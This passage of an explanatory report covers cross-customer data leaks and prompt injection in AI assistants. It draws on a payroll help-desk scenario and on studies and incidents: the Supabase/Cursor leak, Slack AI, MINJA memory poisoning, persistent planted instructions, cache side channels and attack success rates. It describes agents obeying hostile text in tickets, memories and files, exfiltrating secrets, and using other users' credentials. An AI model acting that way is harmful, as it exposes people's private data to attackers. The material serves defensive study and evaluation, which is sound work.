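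The evidence for the design comes from one company's system. Baig and colleagues checked the production filter with one real account and confirmed that the server refuses missing, altered and expired credentials. They did not test whether it accepts valid ones, and they tested the stronger database version only on a local copy. They also say their security argument is not a formal proof. The general mechanism should apply elsewhere, but the timings and the share of rows that crossed between customers may not.

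### The Supabase demonstration

A database filter does not protect customers' data from an agent that connects through an account exempt from the filter. The security firm General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, a company that provides databases for app developers. Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that determine which rows each account may see, so that an app's customers can share one table without seeing each other's data.

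In one demonstration, an attacker posing as a customer wrote a malicious instruction in a support ticket. A developer then asked Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's explanation that Cursor's service account bypassed all row-level security. Cursor could therefore access the whole database. It copied private data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

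Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms how the attack works but objects to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. According to Supabase, the rules stay in force, and the server in this case had higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate, and either way the attack would have exposed the customer data in the table. Supabase also says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

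Supabase had tried to make the model resist such instructions by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and by experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It reports that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". A read-only mode would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. But the agent could still have read everything, and it might have had another way to send the data out. Supabase therefore advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead. That is practical for someone building an app, but a help desk has to work with real records.

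### Tenants in a shared retrieval store

Document search needs its own form of isolation. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that relevance and permission have nothing to do with each other. The haulage company's ticket about late wages may be the best match for the bakery chain's question about late wages. They define a secure search as one that returns

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

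A document from the collection must match the question more closely than a set threshold, and the policy must permit the user to read it.

Arceo and Narsing's design has three layers. The software labels each document with its tenant when the document enters the store, checks permissions before the search, and filters the passages afterwards. All tenants share one model, which is acceptable because the model receives only passages that the user may read. They assume that the model may reveal anything in its context window, so the protection does not depend on the model's behaviour.

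The researchers tested the design with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. In each configuration, users asked 300 questions aimed at another tenant's documents. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of those questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections in each configuration. Without the check, 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden passages, compared with none when the check was on.

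The injections did no better than the ordinary questions because the unprotected store had no barrier to overcome. A result near 100% is expected from a shared store without access control, so it is not an estimate of how often real products leak. The zeros are more informative, but they depend on correct labels and a login system that assigns each user to the right tenant.

The leak rate was also zero when the customer's own software ran the agent and called the protected search. But a customer could modify that software to skip the check, so Arceo and Narsing recommend running the whole process on the provider's server. Running it there added about 3 seconds per request in their tests, while the protected search itself added only about 19 milliseconds.

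The system in the test removed forbidden passages only after the search, which made it nearly useless in a large store. It found all the relevant passages in a store of 100 but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000, because other tenants' passages took up nearly all the search results. At all four sizes tested, the share found equals 100 divided by the number of passages in the store. This pattern looks like a product of the artificial data, so other stores are unlikely to show exactly the same decline. Databases that apply the tenant filter during the search avoid the problem, and Arceo and Narsing recommend using such a database.

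This design would stop the clerk at the bakery chain from retrieving the haulage company's tickets, but an injection could still retrieve them through the support worker's account, because the policy allows that account to read both clients' documents.

### A separate model for each tenant

A more drastic approach is to give each tenant its own copy of the model and its own document store, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*. Their tenants were the human resources, finance, and research and development departments of an imaginary company. They asked each department's model for the other departments' secrets, and none of the prompts succeeded. They do not say how many prompts they tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The result is also unsurprising, since each model had no access to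 the other departments' documents.

The paper's abstract reports a 92% success rate in defending against attacks between tenants, but that figure comes from 55 tests of other weaknesses: 35 attempts to obtain database passwords, of which two succeeded, and 20 log entries, of which two exposed data to the wrong tenant. Using separate models therefore did not remove the risk from shared passwords and logs.

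Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 each, separate models for the payroll firm's two hundred clients would cost $10 million. Even then, if a support worker could open forty of those models from one assistant, that assistant could again be led to read another client's data.

### Shared caches

An unprotected retrieval store can give one customer's documents to another in response to an ordinary question, so a leak between customers is not proof of a prompt injection. Some leaks come from the infrastructure that runs the model and don't involve the documents or tools.

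When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token and stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. The cache takes up a lot of memory, roughly a megabyte per token. If two prompts begin with the same words, the results for those words are identical, so some servers save memory and time by computing them once and reusing them for other customers.

Other customers can also observe some effects of the reuse. In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary user can send guesses to the server and infer from its behaviour, rather than from the text of an answer, whether a guess matches the beginning of someone else's prompt. With enough guesses, the user can reconstruct the prompt. The attack exposes what other customers have recently typed, and the attacker doesn't need to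 write any instruction for the model to follow.

The researchers simulated a shared service running one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, on one graphics processor. When the attacker knew the standard wording around the victim's private details, the attack recovered all or part of those details in 99% of cases on average. In one example, the attacker needed 60 requests to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height. When the attacker had no background knowledge, the average success rate was 95%.

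These rates include partial recoveries, so they are higher than they would be for complete prompts alone. The attack also depends on how much memory the server has and how many people are using it, so the numbers do not describe a large commercial service. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of SGLang, the main server software in the study, and to OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. ByteDance acknowledged the problem.

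Arceo and Narsing's permission check would not prevent this leak, and they explicitly exclude such side channels from their guarantees. A separate model for each tenant would prevent it, as long as the copies did not share a cache. Sharing one model but reusing cached results only within a tenant would cost less, though it gives up some of the savings from caching.

### Dragos's planted credentials

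A company that calls a model over the internet sends its prompts to whoever runs that model. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos investigated what happens to such prompts. The team sent about two million prompts to AI services and planted a unique set of secrets in each one, including web addresses and fake keys for Amazon's cloud service that led to an empty account (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Only the team and the service that received a prompt had any reason to know its secrets, so if someone used a key, the researchers could trace it to the exact prompt and service.

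The researchers found signs of break-ins at at least three providers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that the earliest dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them. The news site anoni.net gives more detail in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) ("Data-handling incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter"). At one provider, the intruders took every request the researchers had sent during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a setting under which a provider is not supposed to keep prompts after answering them.

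Other prompts leaked without a break-in, through a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request. Sellers there could turn on logging and read what customers sent. The sellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and these sellers tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

A Chinese AI laboratory that the article does not name extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts the team sent to its model. Separately, the Chinese company MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had collected addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has since turned this off on the routes it identified. It says it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers in the requests it checked.

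OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, responded on November 22. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models), in some cases as a precaution. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

A login attempt with a fake key is strong evidence, because it means somebody had the text of the prompt and tried to exploit it. A visit to a planted address is weaker evidence, since an automatic security scan can cause one. The method misses anyone who reads a prompt and does nothing with it, so the count of three breached providers is a minimum. The count also can't be used to estimate the share of providers breached across the market, because the team did not choose its services at random.

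None of these leaks required an injected instruction, and better resistance to injection would not have prevented them. If the payroll firm's provider were breached, the intruder could read Maria Keller's record in a prompt from an ordinary help-desk request, and the firm's own log would contain nothing unusual. An injection through the stranger's ticket would leave a request for the haulage company's data in the log. That request would look like any other permitted request, so an investigator would have to compare it with the ticket the support worker had open at the time.

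## How a planted instruction reaches other users of the same service

Comparing a logged request with the ticket that was open at the time helps only if the instruction came from that ticket. The payroll firm's assistant also saves a note on each solved ticket and may retrieve it to answer someone else. Suppose the support worker sees nothing odd in the stranger's ticket and closes it, and the assistant includes part of the stranger's instruction in its note. Three weeks later another support worker, who looks after forty different clients, opens a genuine ticket about late wages. The search retrieves the note, the model follows the instruction in it, and the tool calls run with the second worker's permissions. The open ticket doesn't contain the instruction, and the stranger has had no contact with this worker or these clients.

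A stored injection is an instruction planted in a shared document store or memory, where it stays until the application reads it again. When a search retrieves it for another user, the model acts on it with that user's authority. If the model's output then goes back into the store, the process can repeat.

Any of these steps can fail, but a stored instruction has another chance to work each time a user asks a question. Suppose the search retrieves the note for 2% of questions and the model follows it in 5% of those cases. Each question then has a 0.1% chance of triggering the instruction. A help desk that answers 1,000 questions a week should expect about one successful attack a week until somebody deletes the note.

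Published success rates often cover only some stages of an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack that worked in 76.6% of the tests in which the assistant retrieved the planted memory. Its overall success rate was only 35.6%, because in more than half of the attempts the planted text never reached the model.

### A poisoned retrieval store

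NVIDIA illustrates the cycle with an application that answers questions about people's favourite books from a file that users add to through a web form. One user enters an instruction to ignore the other entries and name the same book for everybody. When someone else asks what Sonia Young likes to read, the search returns both her real entry and the planted one, and the application names the attacker's book. This attack leaks no data and only makes the application give a false answer. In a medical application, the same method could cause every patient who asks about a drug to be told a dangerous dose.

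The attacker in this example planted the text without breaking into anything. An attacker could also plant it by breaking in, or by putting it in a public wiki or code repository that the application's operator was likely to copy.

NVIDIA recommends cleaning whatever enters the store. Developers can limit the length of entries, convert them to a fixed format, have a person review unusual ones and restrict who may contribute. These measures suit book titles, because a form that accepts only titles from a catalogue gives an attacker nowhere to write an instruction. But a support ticket has to accept free text, and David C warns that software cannot mark text as data in a way that the model is certain to respect. For loosely structured stores, NVIDIA advises developers to consider the risk that anyone who has ever had write access can address the model directly, and possibly its users. By that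 standard, anyone who can find the payroll firm's web form can address all of its support workers.

### Slack AI in 2024

In August 2024 PromptArmor reported a flaw of this kind in Slack AI, which answered questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. The attacker, a member of the workspace, posted the instruction in a public channel. Slack AI could retrieve anything the person asking could read, including messages in private channels that the attacker could not open. In the demonstration, the victim had stored an API key in a private conversation and asked Slack AI for it. Slack AI retrieved the key and the attacker's message into the same context window, and its answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker if the victim clicked it.

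Slack first replied that members are supposed to be able to search public channels, which was true, but the complaint was about what the assistant did with the message after finding it. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attack needed an account in the same workspace, so it crossed from one user to another within a single customer. Even so, a company that trusted the permission system to keep private channels private would have had no warning, because that system worked correctly throughout.

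### MINJA and shared memory

People are less likely to know that an assistant's memory is shared than that a public Slack channel is public. Some agents save a record of each task they complete, including the question and the steps they took. When a similar question arrives, they retrieve a few of these records and put them in the context window as examples to imitate. If all users share one memory, the agent can use a record of one user's task as an example when it answers another user.

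Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested whether an ordinary user could exploit an agent's memory. They assume that all users share a single memory, and that the attacker can ask questions and read the answers but cannot edit the memory directly or alter anyone else's questions. The attacker picks a term, such as a patient's number, and tries to make the agent treat later questions about that patient as if they concerned a different patient.

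The attack, MINJA, planted its records in 98.2% of attempts on average. The researchers then asked new questions containing the chosen term and counted how often the agent's reasoning took the false turn:

| Agent | Data | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, medical records | MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medical records | eICU | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shopping | Webshop | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
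| RAP, online shopping | Webshop | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
| Question answering | MMLU | GPT-4 | 68.9% |
| Question answering | MMLU | GPT-4o | 68.9% |

The average success rate is 76.8%. In the MIMIC-III tests, a success meant that someone who asked about one patient received an answer based on another patient's record. This can both disclose medical information and endanger a patient, although the attacker receives nothing. In the shopping tests, a success directed the customer towards a different product.

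These rates depend on a small memory. For each attack on the medical and shopping agents, Dong and colleagues mixed 15 hostile questions with 50 harmless ones, so the attacker supplied nearly a quarter of the traffic. When they increased the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on eICU and for the shopping agent. These results don't show what would happen in a memory with a million records, where the planted ones would compete with far more records for the few places in the context window.

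The hostile questions were hard to detect reliably across applications. A detector with a prompt written for this attack caught 131 of 135 hostile questions in the MIMIC-III tests, but none of the 135 in the shop. A detector with a general prompt caught 53 of the 135 hostile shop questions, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III questions.

MINJA's most important assumption is that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues call this design common and cite a ChatGPT setting named "Improve the model for everyone" as an example. But that setting concerns whether OpenAI may use a person's conversations for training, not whether ChatGPT searches them when other users ask questions. Dong and colleagues also argue that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking the victim's account. An attacker who has done that can already read the victim's data, so MINJA is mainly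 a warning to teams that deliberately pool their agents' experience.

### Contamination without an attacker

Users who share an agent's memory can also spoil each other's results by accident. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents reasonable requests that suited only the person making them. In one case, a user asked for the most frequent lab tests, including microbiology cultures, for a particular dashboard. A later user asked for the most frequent lab tests without mentioning cultures or the dashboard, and received a list that included cultures.

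The researchers ran GPT-4o in the same medical agent and in a simulated Slack workspace, unconnected with Slack AI, where everyone shared one conversation history. They wrote 34 of these special requests and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the request. The earlier request changed the result in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% in the workspace. These results show that the model often treated an instruction meant for one person as if it applied to everyone. They are not estimates of how often users of a real shared assistant get wrong answers, because Yang and colleagues chose pairs in which the request could do damage.

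Nearly all the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers that the user had no reason to question. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user would notice.

Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite each interaction before saving it, to remove whatever applied only to the original user. This reduced the rate to 6% in the workspace, but only to 33% on eICU and 41% on MIMIC-III. The rewriting removed the old request from the text of the medical agent's records, but program code in those records still carried it out. A filter for hostile wording would have caught none of these cases. An investigator who finds one client's rule applied to another client's payroll therefore can't assume that someone planted it.

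### Partitioning the memory

The obvious remedy is to stop one user's search from reaching another user's memories. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a 2026 study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosure between users to pooled retrieval, where a single search covers everyone's entries. In experiments with synthetic users, each of three fixes could block this path:

- dividing the store, so that each user's entries are separate;
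- filtering the entries by owner;
- checking the owner of each retrieved entry before the model receives it.

As with document search, the two fixes that keep a single store work only if the record of who owns each entry is right.

Lin and colleagues require that a memory search return only entries the person asking is allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing apply the same rule to documents.

The payroll firm could satisfy this requirement and still suffer the attack that began with the closed ticket. It wants all its support workers to read the notes on solved tickets, including the one with the stranger's instruction. The requirement controls who may read an entry but not who may write one. Lin and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that every entry come from an authenticated source with permission to write it. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because the assistant had permission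 to write the note but a stranger supplied the text. The assistant was already a confused deputy when it saved the note, weeks before anyone retrieved it.

Real software does not always separate users by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding language models to Java applications. Spring AI's chat memory had a default conversation identifier that could expose one user's data to another if developers did not replace it. The record does not mention an injected instruction. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5, the same as NIST's score for EchoLeak.

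OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a similar default, described in its documentation. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), direct messages may share one main session unless whoever runs the assistant sets up stronger isolation. In the paper's hypothetical example, a student in a laboratory asks OpenClaw to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. When another student later asks who is free on Friday, the first student's appointment may affect the answer. The default makes sense for one person with several devices, but it is risky when people in a laboratory share the assistant.

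A service can also separate its customers correctly but fail to separate users within one customer. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that checked an agent's tenant but not its group. The service had each agent's identity, but the code that returned entries didn't use it. An agent with low trust could therefore read another group's entry if it had the entry's identifier, even though the service's own rules prohibited this. The service's developers fixed the flaw, and in a retest on May 31, 2026, the service refused all 36 improper reads and allowed all 36 proper ones.

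### When a memory contains another user's password

The harm from a mixed memory depends on what the model does with the wrong person's entry. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied the case where the entry is a password. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 invented people have accounts for shopping, email and payments. The researchers separated three events: another user's credential reaches the context window (E), the agent acts in that user's account (B), and the account changes (S). The chance of a change is then

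Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

This holds if the agent can access another account only with a credential it was shown, and if that account can be changed only through its own login. Both conditions are true in AppWorld, but the second would be false in a product where people can edit each other's files.

The researchers put 763 past logins from all the users into one store and retrieved five notes per task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, at least one retrieved note contained another user's credential. Agents rarely used these credentials, however. DeepSeek Flash acted in the wrong account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. Measuring only how often credentials were exposed would therefore greatly overestimate the number of accounts misused. The passwords were still in the model's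 context, though, where an attacker could request them through an injected instruction.

To find out what makes an agent use the wrong credential, So and colleagues then built a deliberately difficult case. They removed the user's own credential for one app, put another person's valid one in its place, and changed only the wording around it. These are the numbers of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account:

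| How the memory presented the credential | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record, with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
| The same record, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 |
| A note on an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| The same note, naming the owner in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For DeepSeek Flash and the record with no owner, Pr[E] is 1 by design, Pr[B | E] is 31/35, and the account changed in 10 of those 31 runs. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10/35, or about 29%. This understates the harm because the researchers counted only changes, which leaves out cases where an agent reads someone's mail without changing anything.

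Across all the models and both sets of tasks, naming the owner in the note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Restoring the user's own credential beside the foreign record cut misuse from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials was much less effective, and Claude Sonnet 5 still misused the record in 25 of 35 runs. The notes that named owners slightly reduced task completion when memory held only correct credentials, with each model completing three to five fewer tasks.

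A label helps only if it names the credential's real owner. When the researchers labeled the other person's credential with the requester's name, DeepSeek Flash used it in 13 runs with one wording and 32 with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 19 and 30. If outsiders can influence what the assistant writes into memory, they may also be able to influence the label, so the service should take the owner's name from the login system. So and colleagues recommend labels as a second layer behind access control.

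Ordinary tests of an agent's competence can miss these errors. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. In one of them, DeepSeek Flash bought the earbuds the user asked for but paid with another person's saved card.

### Instructions that outlast the session

Most tests of prompt injection end with the session in which the model first reads the hostile text. Two 2026 benchmarks also covered later sessions or requests. Both tested a single user's assistant, so their results apply only by extrapolation to shared memory, where the later session would belong to another person.

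Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, placed instructions in emails, web pages and documents that a personal assistant read during ordinary work. The attacker was an outsider who wrote the instructions and had no further contact with the assistant. An instruction could persist in a memory file, which the software loads at the start of every session, or in a list of scheduled tasks, which the assistant carries out at intervals with no user present. In a later session, the assistant could leak whatever private material the user had at that time, for example by sending a message or web request to the attacker's address.

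The researchers recorded how often each model saved the instruction, then started five fresh sessions and recorded how often it acted. These are the numbers of attacks, out of 30 through scheduled tasks and 36 through memory:

| Model | Scheduled: saved | Acted, session 1 | Acted, session 5 | Memory: saved | Acted, session 1 | Acted, session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
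| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The models differed widely in how readily they saved the instruction, but once they had saved it, most of them usually obeyed it. GPT-5.4's result is based on only one saved task and three saved memories, too few to conclude much from its apparent consistency.

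Xu and colleagues conclude that planted instructions do not fade. This is partly due to the study's design, in which the memory file stayed the same and every session began from nearly identical input. A real assistant would add to its memory and perhaps summarise it over the following weeks, which could bury the instruction or spread it to other entries. A safer conclusion is that nothing in the agent removed the instruction on its own. Even when the researchers told the agents at the start of a session that they could edit these files and challenge suspicious entries, no agent corrected or deleted anything. On a second agent system, Hermes, instructions in memory were less effective but still worked.

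The other benchmark, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared an immediate attack with one that waits for a later, unrelated request. The instruction or false fact could wait in the conversation, in memory or in a skill, a reusable procedure that the agent writes for itself. These are the average success rates for seven models:

| What the outsider planted | Immediate attack | Waiting in the conversation | Waiting in memory | Waiting in a skill |
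|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs a detail from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6.2% of the immediate instructions but 92.6% of those in a skill. False facts were especially effective in the conversation. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete an old product from a shop, and the agent would use a product number the attacker had supplied. A monitor that checked only whether the user had asked to delete a product would have approved the deletion.

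The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether delay helps the attacker. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, all five models carried out instructions delivered through memory less often than immediate ones, although the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tiny (22.2% against 22.9%). Li and colleagues found that delayed attacks succeeded more often on average, but they used a separate template for each attack type and storage location, so the hostile text changed along with the delay. Their comparison shows that a low success rate for immediate attacks does not guarantee safety against delayed ones, but it does not isolate the effect of the delay.

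Stopping a test after one failed attempt also understates the risk. When Qwen3.5-Plus had written a planted instruction to memory, the attack succeeded at the first later request in 41.0% of cases. Li and colleagues retried the failed cases once in a new session, and the total rose to 85.6%. As more requests passed, success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% over 20 requests when the false fact was only in the conversation, but it hardly fell when the fact was in a skill.

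Language models simulated most of the tools in this benchmark, so there were no real access controls to block the attack. The researchers also ran 150 cases per model in OpenCode, a real agent program, with working file and database tools and invented data. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of these cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Removing a planted instruction

Deleting the original entry may not be enough. Lin and colleagues explain that an assistant can copy the entry's content into summaries, search indexes and lessons for later tasks. They cite a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones, in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything the agents had derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

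Thorough removal can make an assistant's answers worse. Lin and colleagues also describe LinEra, a system that deletes every memory derived from a deleted source. In one test, 1% of the turns in a set of conversations were removed. When the assistant had summarised whole sessions at a time, this erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the quality score for its answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the deletion erased 3.8% of the memories and the score barely changed. An operator who wants to be able to clean up a shared memory therefore has to decide in advance how much conversation to summarise at a time.

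### From one assistant to the next

A planted instruction can also get into text the assistant writes for other people. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a mock email assistant. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this with assistants that had private memories and no means of contacting each other. Their users exchanged ordinary files, and each assistant read and wrote files only when its user asked.

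One file from an outsider started the spread. In the paper's larger simulations, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the longest chains had eight hand-offs. The users, files and tasks were all synthetic. The main data set contained 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, and the main version of the attack worked only if an assistant could send files to an outside service.

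These conditions favour the attacker, so the percentages are not a forecast for real offices. In the simulations, partitioning did not stop the instruction from spreading. No assistant could search another's memory, but users kept giving each other files that contained the instruction.

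## How often these injections succeed in tests, and what is known of real attacks

Researchers usually measure how well an injection works by its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the injected goal. For a leak, the strictest test is whether the private data reaches a server that the researchers control, which they can confirm from the server's log.

Tests with a looser definition of success report higher rates for the same behaviour. Suppose a stranger's ticket leads the help-desk assistant to open the haulage company's pay records, but the assistant never sends them anywhere. A test that counts only data reaching an outside server would record a failed attack. The hotel experiment counted any retrieval of another hotel's data, so under its criterion this attempt would be a leak.

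An attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because an assistant that refuses every request has a rate of zero. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, therefore gives an agent office, travel and banking tasks and records how many the agent completes with and without an attack, as well as how often the attacker succeeds. InjecAgent, also from 2024, separates data theft from attacks that harm the user directly, such as an unwanted payment. It divides theft into two steps, in which the agent first fetches the data and then sends it to the attacker.

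Both benchmarks use simulated tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) points out that research on these attacks has mostly tested whether they can succeed under controlled conditions, which leaves open whether anyone is trying them.

### Low rates over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

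1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of injections work and a stranger files 200 hostile tickets with the payroll firm, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, so one refusal doesn't make the next more likely. Real attempts break this assumption, and the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Suppose the 1% average arises because one assistant in a hundred always obeys and the others never do. Someone who sends 200 tickets to a single firm then still has only a 1% chance. An attacker who learns from refusals, however, can raise the success rate over time, as AI agents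 did when helping researchers find the ReLeak flaws.

If each hostile email has a 1% chance of success, 10,000 of them will produce 100 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The assumption of independence therefore matters a lot to a firm that wants to know whether it will be breached, but much less to a criminal who writes to thousands of firms and doesn't care which of them leaks.

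Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, allow a check on the formula. According to the technology site VentureBeat, a single attempt against an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight tries and been close to 100% long before the 200th. So the attempts were far from independent, and in about a fifth of cases all 200 failed. Applying the formula to the single-attempt rate would have overstated the risk, though 78.6% is still high.

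Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. An operator therefore can't assume that a success rate measured in one product applies to the same model in another.

### The web-search experiment

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured only data theft, using the strict test. They built an agent that could fetch web pages and search a company's internal knowledge base, which contained a secret about a fictional project. They hid an instruction in a web page that looked like an ordinary article, and a user asked the agent to summarise the article. The agent could leak the secret through the same tool it used to fetch the page, and the attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

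They started from 89 templates for the instruction and tried each one unmodified and in 11 altered forms, which made 1,068 attacks per model. They ran every attack once against each of 28 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attacks that delivered the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 8.2% |
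| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4, 70 billion parameters | 6.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4% |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate across the 28 models was 7.5%, but half of them were below 2%, and Grok 4 alone accounted for more than a third of the successful attacks. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate for any one product.

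Rall and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance. The larger Hermes model leaked far less than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 leaked more than three times as often as the smaller one. The researchers suspect that training matters more. None of the four OpenAI models they tested had a leak rate above 1.2%, which they credit to OpenAI's practice of teaching models to rank instructions by source. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training, and it can't rule out that some models leaked less because they were less capable. To leak the secret, a model had to look it up, put it into a request and send the request, so a model too weak to complete those steps would score as well as one that recognised the attack.

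Altering the templates mostly made them less effective. The originals worked in more than 12% of runs and heavily altered versions in far fewer, so the overall success rates would have been higher if the researchers had tried fewer variations. Attackers have no reason to use an average template, and the best ones, unmodified, worked on up to 30% of the models. Several of the most effective had been public since 2023 or earlier.

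A model that resists all 1,068 attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.28%. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The 0.28% limit assumes that the 1,068 tests were independent, but they were variations on only 89 templates. Rall and colleagues also note that repeating an attack might have raised its success rate.

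In other respects, the test favoured the attacker. The researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the page into the agent's search results. No filter or monitor protected the agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many were small and cheap, so the table shows how much models differed, not how the best ones perform now.

### What the 2026 system cards report

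Developers publish test results for newer models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside AI security company. Such a ranking compares models on the same attacks, but by itself it does not show how often the best model still fails.

The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate from the same card for attacks that adapt to the model's responses. In coding tasks, Claude Fable 5, the version of the model for general use, failed in 0.41% of cases, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The agency says there were 200 attempts per scenario, but it doesn't say whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. If it is the rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent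 attempts has a 56% chance of success. If it already allows for 200 attempts, the chance is 0.41%. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which reading applies.

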